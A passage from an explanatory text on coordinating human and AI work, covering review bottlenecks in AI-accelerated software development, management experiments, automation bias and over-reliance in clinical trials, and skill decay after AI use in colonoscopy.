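Once the hospital's board has accepted the director's advice, people and AI systems have to turn it into finished work. Coordination means deciding who or what does each task, making the parts fit and resolving conflicts between them. The electricians and the ventilation installers both need the space above the operating theatre ceilings, and the inspector has to see it before anyone closes it. Without coordination, someone may have to take a ceiling down again even if each firm did its own job well.

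### Faster production moves the queue

Suppose six engineers handle changes to the hospital's drawings. Five of them draft two changes a week each, and the sixth can review 12 a week to check that they fit together. The team completes ten changes a week. If AI doubles the speed of drafting, 20 drafts arrive each week, but the reviewer can still check only 12. Output rises by 20% instead of 100%, and the backlog grows by eight drafts a week. After ten weeks it holds 80, and a new draft waits almost seven weeks for review.

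If one drafter moves to review, four drafters produce 16 changes and two reviewers have time to check them all. Output is then 60% higher than before the team used AI, and the move requires no new people or software. The 60% figure assumes that a drafter can review as well as the original reviewer, which may not be true. The team could also give some of the review to an AI, or stop reviewing minor changes.

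### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the product.

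The company reached the target in the tenth month. AI may not account for all of the increase, because part of it occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. He and colleagues estimate AI's effect on output per developer at between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
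| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Together, the figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but that the number no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Managers' own coding increased by about 86%, the largest proportional rise of any group, so some of the people responsible for coordinating the work were also adding to it.

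The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the AI reviewers were good enough, or much of the human review had never caught anything. The damage may also take longer to appear, since the reversal rate does not include unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to modify later. He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems about right.

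They conclude that human attention becomes the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Their data only partly support this. Human review slowed the work, but the company overcame the delay by requiring less review. A hospital project has less freedom to do this when the law requires an inspector's approval.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in parts of the code created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older parts, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. New work may be easier to speed up when it has fewer connections to old work, but the newer code also used more modern technology, which could also explain the difference.

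The pattern in open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people were less likely to review changes with traceable AI involvement, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a minority of very active contributors may explain it.

### More code, but few extra products

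*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that users can install. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

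| Type of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The figure for pull requests is fairly close to the doubling at the company in He and colleagues' study. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies arises because their measurements end at different stages of software development.

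Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort, much of it human. They estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If output from the previous stage rises by a factor A and the effort at this stage stays fixed, this stage's output rises by a factor of

[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

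Here θ measures how strongly this stage depends on the previous one. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in incoming work raises output by about 0.5%. Doubling the incoming work raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. With a second stage of the same kind, an unlimited supply to the first would raise final output by only 10%.

These calculations hold human effort fixed at every stage, but the six engineers could respond to AI by moving someone to review. Demirer and colleagues also inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of output and did not time any reviewers. Part of that pattern may come from how releases are counted. A release with ten new features counts the same as one with two, so developers who put more into each release would look less productive than they were.

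The last constraint may lie outside the software team. More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but their total use in the first three months after release did not rise. Either many of them were not worth using or people had not found them yet. Adding reviewers would not help much with either problem, and the first is partly a failure of judgement about what to build.

### What project managers say has changed

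*Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (de Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos, 2026) draws on written answers from ten managers at a large software organisation, based mainly in South America. They supervised at least 30 of the organisation's roughly 70 active projects, and nearly all said their teams used language models frequently or always.

Several managers said estimates were harder to make because AI sped up some tasks while others needed more time for checking. One had started to include review and integration explicitly in plans, and had also needed to decide in which activities people could use AI freely and which required stricter review. Managers also reported seeing less of how the work was done, since part of it now happened in private exchanges between a developer and a model. They said they relied more on their own judgement as a result, and mostly settled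 questions about AI case by case.

The study is useful for describing what can change, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers invited 25 managers, and those with the most to say about AI may have been the most likely to reply. They switched from interviews to a questionnaire because the managers were busy, so they could not ask follow-up questions. Two managers described the loss of visibility in almost identical words, which suggests they may have chosen a ready-made answer. Managers also have an interest in believing that their judgement matters more than ever. The researchers did not measure how long checking took or compare projects with and without AI.

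The loss of visibility may also be temporary, because an AI agent can record every step it takes, which few developers do. A manager would still need the time and knowledge to understand the record, or another AI to summarise it.

### Social skills as cheaper handovers

*The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) offers an economic model of why working well with others is valuable. In the model, workers trade tasks much as countries trade goods. Cognitive skill raises a worker's average productivity, while social skill reduces what is lost in trading. The model treats this loss like "iceberg costs" in trade theory, where part of a shipment is lost on the way. At work, the loss is the effort that goes into meetings and misunderstandings.

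Suppose two engineers produce packages that each contain a drawing and a cost estimate. One needs two hours for a drawing and six for an estimate, and the other needs six and two. Working separately, each takes eight hours per package, so together they finish ten in a 40-hour week. If each did only the task they are quick at, they could finish 20, as long as handovers took no time. If each also spends two hours per package on meetings and corrections, they finish ten, the same as when working separately. If each spends only half an hour, they finish 16.

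AI could make social skill and good handovers more valuable by speeding up specialists, or less valuable by making everyone good at every task. If AI let both engineers do either task in two hours, they could finish 20 packages without talking to each other, and their social skill would add nothing to output. If AI instead halved all their working times, they would finish 20 packages working separately. Working together, they would finish nearly 27 with half-hour handovers, but only 13 with two-hour ones.

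Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. One possible reason is that computers were bad at dealing with people, which is much less true now. In notes for a podcast, Deming still expects social skills to be the human advantage most likely to last, but cautions that AI could become good at social interaction too.

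### How to tell who manages well

Good managers are hard to tell from managers who happen to have good teams. *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by randomly assigning each manager to four teams. The 555 participants, mostly students, worked in groups of one manager and two workers.

Each team had to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its overall score was the lowest of its scores on the three types. The manager could move people between problem types at any time. Each worker's screen showed only the score for the type that worker was on, so the manager had to ask the workers to find out which score was lowest.

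The researchers predicted each team's score from how well its members had done alone, then compared the prediction with the result. A single good result could be luck, but a manager whose teams repeatedly beat their predictions is probably improving their performance. Replacing an average manager with one a standard deviation better (better than about 84% of managers) raised a team's performance by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average team ahead of about 59% of teams.

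People who wanted to be in charge did slightly worse as managers than people chosen by lottery, and tended to overrate their social skills. The best predictors of success were fluid intelligence and a test of "economic decision-making", which measures how well someone allocates limited resources. A test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes did not strongly predict success, which does not fit well with the idea that managers are valuable for their social skills.

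Weidmann and colleagues found that good managers monitored progress, matched people to tasks and kept them motivated, though matching mattered least. Managers one standard deviation above average made about half as many monitoring errors as others.

Working with strangers for fifteen minutes is not much like working on a building project, but there is some evidence from real workplaces. At a South American retail chain, a manager who was one standard deviation better raised a store's annual sales by an estimated $4.1 million, or about 25%. The same decision-making test predicted which managers did well. According to Deming's podcast notes, the added profit was $180,000 to $240,000 a year, which is a better figure to compare with a salary. The chain did not assign managers to stores at random, so these estimates are less reliable than those from the laboratory.

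### Does skill with people carry over to AI agents?

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), 249 people each led six teams of human followers and six teams of AI followers. The teams solved puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down, using clues spread among their members. The leader had to draw out the clues through conversation and decide how likely each answer was.

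People who led humans well also tended to lead AI agents well. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. The corrected correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers adjusted for skills such as puzzle-solving, fluid intelligence and typing speed.

Good leaders of both human and AI teams asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversation, but did not write more words overall. Human teams did better when their leader's messages expressed more positive emotion, but AI teams did not. Skill at reading emotions predicted success with both kinds of team, slightly more strongly for human teams. This skill may have mattered here but not in the manager experiment because these puzzles depended almost entirely on conversation.

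An organisation that needs people to direct AI agents could reasonably start with its good team leaders. But the experiment did not test whether practice with agents makes anyone better at leading people. Its agents stood in for human teammates in a short puzzle, whereas an agent at work may run for hours and change a thousand files. The researchers have also not yet compared scores on the AI test with leadership in real jobs.

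### Could AI agents do the coordinating?

Anghel and Cioara propose networks of AI agents that would divide the work of coordination. Some agents would take roles such as project manager, risk manager or scrum master (the person who keeps an agile team's process running). Others would specialise in planning, execution or reporting. The proposal does not show that such a network would work.

The experiments with human managers give the idea some indirect support. With three people and three types of problem, there were only 27 ways to assign the work, and a program could compare them all instantly. Software that displayed all three scores would also have removed much of the need for monitoring. Neither experiment used an AI as the manager or leader, although both designs would suit such a test well. The software company provides evidence from real work, where AI took over much of the review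 without a visible rise in reversed changes.

Other results are less favourable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites SaaSBench, a recent benchmark on which AI still struggles to configure business systems and connect their parts. It also describes how a physicist supervising a coding agent noticed that a calculation was physically invalid, although it had passed its numerical tests. In the sprint-planning experiment, the team that followed an AI's plan was slowest to recover when the client changed its mind, but that AI had no access to the client's systems.

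Human performance is already a poor reason to keep a person in charge of dividing up and tracking work. An AI with access to every schedule on the hospital site could find the clash above the theatre ceilings sooner than the director and propose an order of work that avoids it. People may still be better than AI at motivating a team, but the evidence here does not compare human managers with AI ones.

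Missing information is a better reason. The managers in the experiment could trust the scores their workers read out, since nobody gained by inflating them. On a building site, a foreman who is behind schedule may say that the ducts are nearly finished. The director learns more by going to look, or by being someone the foreman can safely tell about the problem. Cameras and sensors will reveal some of this, but they probably won't show that two foremen have stopped speaking to each other.

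People also still need to check that the parts fit, but they can't check everything as fast as AI produces it, so they need skill in choosing what to check. A reviewer with time for only 12 of 20 drawings should check those that affect several trades or where mistakes would be expensive to undo, and leave the rest to software.

Resolving a conflict often requires authority as well as a good plan. If the ventilation installers go first, the electricians lose a week, and someone has to decide whether to pay them for it. An AI can recommend the order of work and estimate the cost, but the electricians will want the instruction from someone who is entitled to give it under the contract and will still be on the project when they submit their bill.

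## Over-reliance: when human review helps and when it fails

A reviewer who can check only 12 of the hospital's 20 new drawings has to choose them well and then improve them. Reviewers miss mistakes in an AI's work, and they also change things that were right. If the AI is accurate enough, those wrong changes can do more harm than the reviewer's correct changes do good.

### Reasonable trust and over-reliance

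Following an AI prediction that turns out to be wrong is not by itself over-reliance. Suppose an AI predicts whether each delivery to the hospital site will arrive on the promised day, and it is right 95% of the time. The site manager is right 80% of the time and cannot tell which of the AI's predictions are wrong. The manager does best by accepting all of them, because the AI is wrong about 5 deliveries in every 100 and the manager would be wrong about 20.

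A manager over-relies on AI when they accept its prediction but could have done better themselves. For example, the AI might predict that the ventilation units will arrive on Tuesday, while an unread email from the supplier says they are still at the factory. Whether the manager should check also depends on the effort required. They should read the email, but they need not drive three hours to a warehouse to confirm a box of screws.

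Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. A manager who has stopped reading suppliers' emails is complacent even if every prediction that week is right. Automation bias includes errors of commission, such as acting on a wrong prediction, and errors of omission, such as missing a late delivery that the system did not flag.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and so the wrong remedy. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason why people miss errors when a computer is helping them. For example, if a manager misses a supplier's email because the screen hides it, changing the screen would help more than training the manager to be vigilant.

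### When does review improve accuracy?

Let a be the AI's accuracy, d the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)d, the errors it corrects, is greater than af, the correct answers it spoils.

If an AI is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but spoils 5% of its correct answers, the review lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.75%. Out of 1,000 answers, the reviewer corrects 25 of the 50 wrong ones but spoils about 48 of the 950 right ones. This reviewer is ten times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but because the AI gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, that ratio would have to exceed 19 for the review to improve accuracy.

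The same reviewer would help a weaker AI.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy after review (d = 0.5, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 92.75% |
| 99% | 94.55% |

Review lowers accuracy once the AI's own accuracy exceeds d / (d + f), or about 91% here. A review process set up for last year's model may therefore make this year's less accurate. In practice, d and f would change as well. People may interfere less with a better AI, which lowers f, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which lowers d.

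Reviewing fewer answers can help. Suppose the AI marks 200 of the 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. If the reviewer checks only those 200, with the same d and f, they correct 20 errors and spoil 8 right answers, so accuracy rises to 96.2%. This gain depends on the AI's doubtful marks roughly matching the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### When errors differ in cost

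Accuracy counts every error equally, but a misplaced socket costs less than a duct that blocks a sprinkler. Let a be the share of AI answers that are right, d the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right answers the reviewer spoils. If each correction avoids an average loss of L and each spoiled answer costs an average of S, review reduces losses when (1 − a)dL is greater than afS, before counting the reviewer's time.

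With the 95% AI and the reviewer above, review saves money only if L is more than 1.9 times S. If a corrected error saves the hospital £10,000 (L) and a spoiled answer costs it £1,000 (S), reviewing 1,000 drawings saves £250,000 and costs £47,500. The hospital gains about £200 per drawing before paying the reviewer, even though more drawings end up wrong than without review.

L has to be the average for the errors the reviewer corrects. A reviewer who catches misplaced sockets but misses blocked sprinklers may have a fairly high d and still save very little.

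### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Researchers worried about human review long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed industrial plants where automatic controls did most of the work and an operator watched for faults. Companies had installed the controls because they did the job better than the operator, but then asked the operator to check that the controls were doing it properly.

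Bainbridge gave two reasons to expect operators to have trouble supervising computers. First, experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Second, operators cannot follow a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, so they can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, they have little basis for judging its results.

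This second argument is strongest when the operator has only the data the computer has. It is weaker when the operator has other evidence, such as a leaking pipe noticed on the way to the control room.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested people's monitoring in a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced each event and told them what to do.

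The students faced 100 events over eight flights. The aid did not flag six of them and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka's team had warned the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. This was over-reliance, since a glance at the gauges would have given the right answer. It happened even though the students underestimated the aid, which they thought announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

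Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a serious warning about cockpit design. However, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7. The totals also seem to credit the students without the aid with correct responses to all six events on which it gave wrong instructions, so they may understate the aid's benefit. The aid prevented more errors than it introduced, but whether it would make a real cockpit safer depends on which errors cause crashes.

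Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together research on complacency and automation bias, which had mostly developed separately. They explained both largely by where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when someone has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as the joystick did with the gauges. That would explain why students who distrusted the aid still obeyed it.

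### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the averages in standard deviations. They are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the systems were much simpler than today's language models.

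| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choices from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content such as text or images | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

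AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did show a gain on creative work, but it could be due to chance because it comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons. There is stronger evidence that results differed between creative work and choices.

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. To get from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust an AI's answer.

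The formula gives another reason for the pattern, since the same reviewer helps a weak AI and harms a strong one. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, so the results provide little evidence about assigning people and AI the parts each does better.

### Doctors working with language models

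Some of the best experiments now come from medicine, because researchers can give doctors cases with known answers. According to a summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), by October 2026 clinicians with a language model had outperformed clinicians without one on several measures of diagnosis, but had not necessarily outperformed the model itself.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from medical texts, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

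| | Decisions | Right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right at first | 473 | 467 |
| Only the AI right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong (d ≈ 0.34) and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (f ≈ 0.10). Review therefore added 4.2 percentage points of accuracy and lost 9.1, so the doctors with the AI were almost five points less accurate than the AI alone.

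This study used Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model. GPT-5 answered about 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly. If doctors changed 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones too, accuracy after review would be only about 90%, even if they caught every one of its errors. Doctors might well interfere less with a model they knew to be better, so this calculation illustrates a risk more than it predicts a result.

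How the doctors and the AI work together also matters. In the trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the clinician's, listed the disagreements and criticised both analyses.

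The 70 clinicians in the second trial scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either score with AI support. The structured comparison seems to have removed most of the gap, although the two trials had different participants. When clinicians answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

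When asked for a second opinion, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently. But when it had already seen the clinician's answer, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases that the researchers sampled, compared with 3% when it went first. A clinician who takes that agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own answer repeated.

In other trials, researchers plant errors in the AI's advice to see who catches them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, involved 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower than those who received sound advice, so neither the training nor the option not to consult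 ChatGPT was enough to protect them.

A larger trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Some of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the three other models, rather than the doctors, may have done much of the checking.

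### Why people miss errors

Human review may fail when AI errors are rare, because people stop looking for what they seldom find. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

A run of good advice can have a similar effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly by inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82.3% to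 45.5%, but more than half of their ratings were still wrong.

Such experiments use frequent planted errors to test whether people can resist bad advice. They do not show how much harm to expect in practice, because real systems may err much less often. Trials like the one reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) show how often people need to resist bad advice. Pathologists in that trial used an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The trial found that someone had done worse by adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those 120. Accuracy improved whether the AI's confidence was high or low.

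The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong labels if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers are therefore likely to approve more wrong suggestions when approval takes one click but every change requires a written reason.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure adds to over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. This may be because a person in a hurry can save time either by skipping the check or by ignoring the AI.

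Fluent writing may also make people less critical. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. There is better evidence about citations that appear to support the AI. When the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a cited passage supported the AI, but in only 2 of 25 if they thought none did. A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer when it doesn't. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the passages, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made the passages seem more supportive.

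Human review also fails when there is too much to check, however careful and well-meaning the reviewer is. If an AI agent on the hospital project asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking everything takes ten hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people facing a stream of such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

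Those shortcuts are sensible up to a point, since nobody can read everything. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build agents around what a supervisor can realistically follow. They wrote a position paper, so they do not measure how many harmful actions supervisors miss or test whether the proposed designs would help. They also say less about having other AI systems do the first round of checking, which software companies already do on a large scale.

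### What workers report about their own checking

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking.

This survey relies on workers' own accounts and did not test whether they had caught the AI's errors, though people often cite it as evidence that AI makes workers careless. Someone who is confident because the AI has been right about similar things fifty times may be checking as much as they should. The survey also can't show whether confidence reduces checking or whether people who dislike checking persuade themselves that the AI is reliable.

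Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, questioned students and staff at one German campus three times over six months. By the third round, nearly all used AI every day. They also set four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest, but people's confidence in their answers did not fall to match. The researchers conclude that the difficult part of working with AI has shifted from producing solutions to verifying them.

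That may be true, but this study offers little evidence for it. The fall in accuracy is between easier and harder problems, not between earlier and later rounds, and people would do worse on harder problems even without AI. The study had no comparison group and no statistical tests. The rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people left while others joined, so even changes over time may reflect who took part. The study is best read as a description of habits among keen early users.

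### People also reject good advice

In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times. They failed to correct a wrong answer in 61 cases where the AI was right. Under-reliance therefore led to more than three times as many wrong answers as over-reliance did. Making these doctors more sceptical of the AI could easily have made them less accurate.

In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who had access to it scored 76%. Margondai and colleagues also describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own when it was not. The players who edited an AI's bargaining offers may also have given it too little weight.

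If the skin doctors had chosen correctly whenever they and the AI disagreed, they would have reached 94%, well above the AI's 87.5%, so these results are not a reason for organisations to always accept the AI's answer. The doctors were right in some cases where the AI was wrong, but they could not reliably tell which cases those were. Telling them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not have solved that problem.

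Rules that require human review often assume that people can do it effectively. In a 2022 study cited by Margondai and colleagues, Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight required. Such policies can even make things worse by making a flawed system appear supervised.

Review works best when the reviewer has evidence that the AI lacks, since that makes it easier to catch errors without spoiling right answers. The hospital could test this with its delivery records. Suppose the AI predicts 90 of the next 100 deliveries correctly, and the site manager changes 12 of its predictions, correcting four and spoiling eight. Review has lowered accuracy from 90% to 86%. The records might also show that the manager telephoned the supplier before three of the changes, and that all three were right, while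 only one of the nine changes made on instinct was. The manager should keep telephoning suppliers and stop overruling the AI on instinct. Accuracy would have been 93% if the manager had made only the three changes that followed a call.

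## Skill loss among experienced workers

The hospital's site manager improves on the AI's delivery predictions by phoning suppliers, but has to know which ones to call. That knowledge came from years of predicting deliveries without help. If the AI now makes all the predictions, the manager may gradually lose it.

### What would prove that a skill has decayed?

Good results with AI support can hide skill decay, the decline in unaided performance that comes from lack of practice. For example, a scheduler who used to find 80% of the clashes in a building programme without AI might now find only 65% alone, but their results will still look excellent if the AI finds 95%.

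To prove decay, researchers need to test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with people who did not use it. Suppose a group of schedulers finds 16 of 20 planted clashes before getting an AI, and 13 a year later with the AI switched off. A similar group that never had the AI goes from 16 to 15, perhaps because the second test was harder. The AI accounts for about two of the three extra clashes the first group missed.

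The schedulers may have lost some ability, or they may have looked less carefully because they were used to the AI catching clashes. Researchers could repeat the test with a reward for every clash found. If the schedulers find 16 again, they still had the ability. The speed of recovery is another clue, since people can start paying attention again the same day but may need weeks to relearn a method.

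People can also pick up bad habits from an AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this "mis-skilling" and notes that it can happen at any stage of a career.

### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

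In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was installed with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to it.

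| Examinations without AI | Before the AI arrived (795) | After it arrived (648) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancer found | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

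Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the fall. The doctors had the AI for only about three months, and in that time they performed at least 648 examinations without it, compared with 795 before. If the fall was real, reduced attention explains it better than lost ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI assisted them.

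In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors were shifting their skill to other tasks. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. That is plausible, but the letter has no data on where the doctors' attention went.

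### What else could explain the fall?

The doctors were much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres examine more patients for other reasons. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors might miss more, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

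The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%. Budzyń and colleagues reply that adenomas are more common in men, so the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. Their adjustment for age and sex helps, but they did not know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected purely at random.

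With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% at the same centres before they had any AI. That difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the extra work or the change in patients had lowered detection both with and without the AI.

A few doctors may account for much of the result. Adenoma detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about two-thirds of them patients of the female doctors. Part of the fall could have happened even without AI if detection was unusually high in the first three months. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centres that began with the highest rates.

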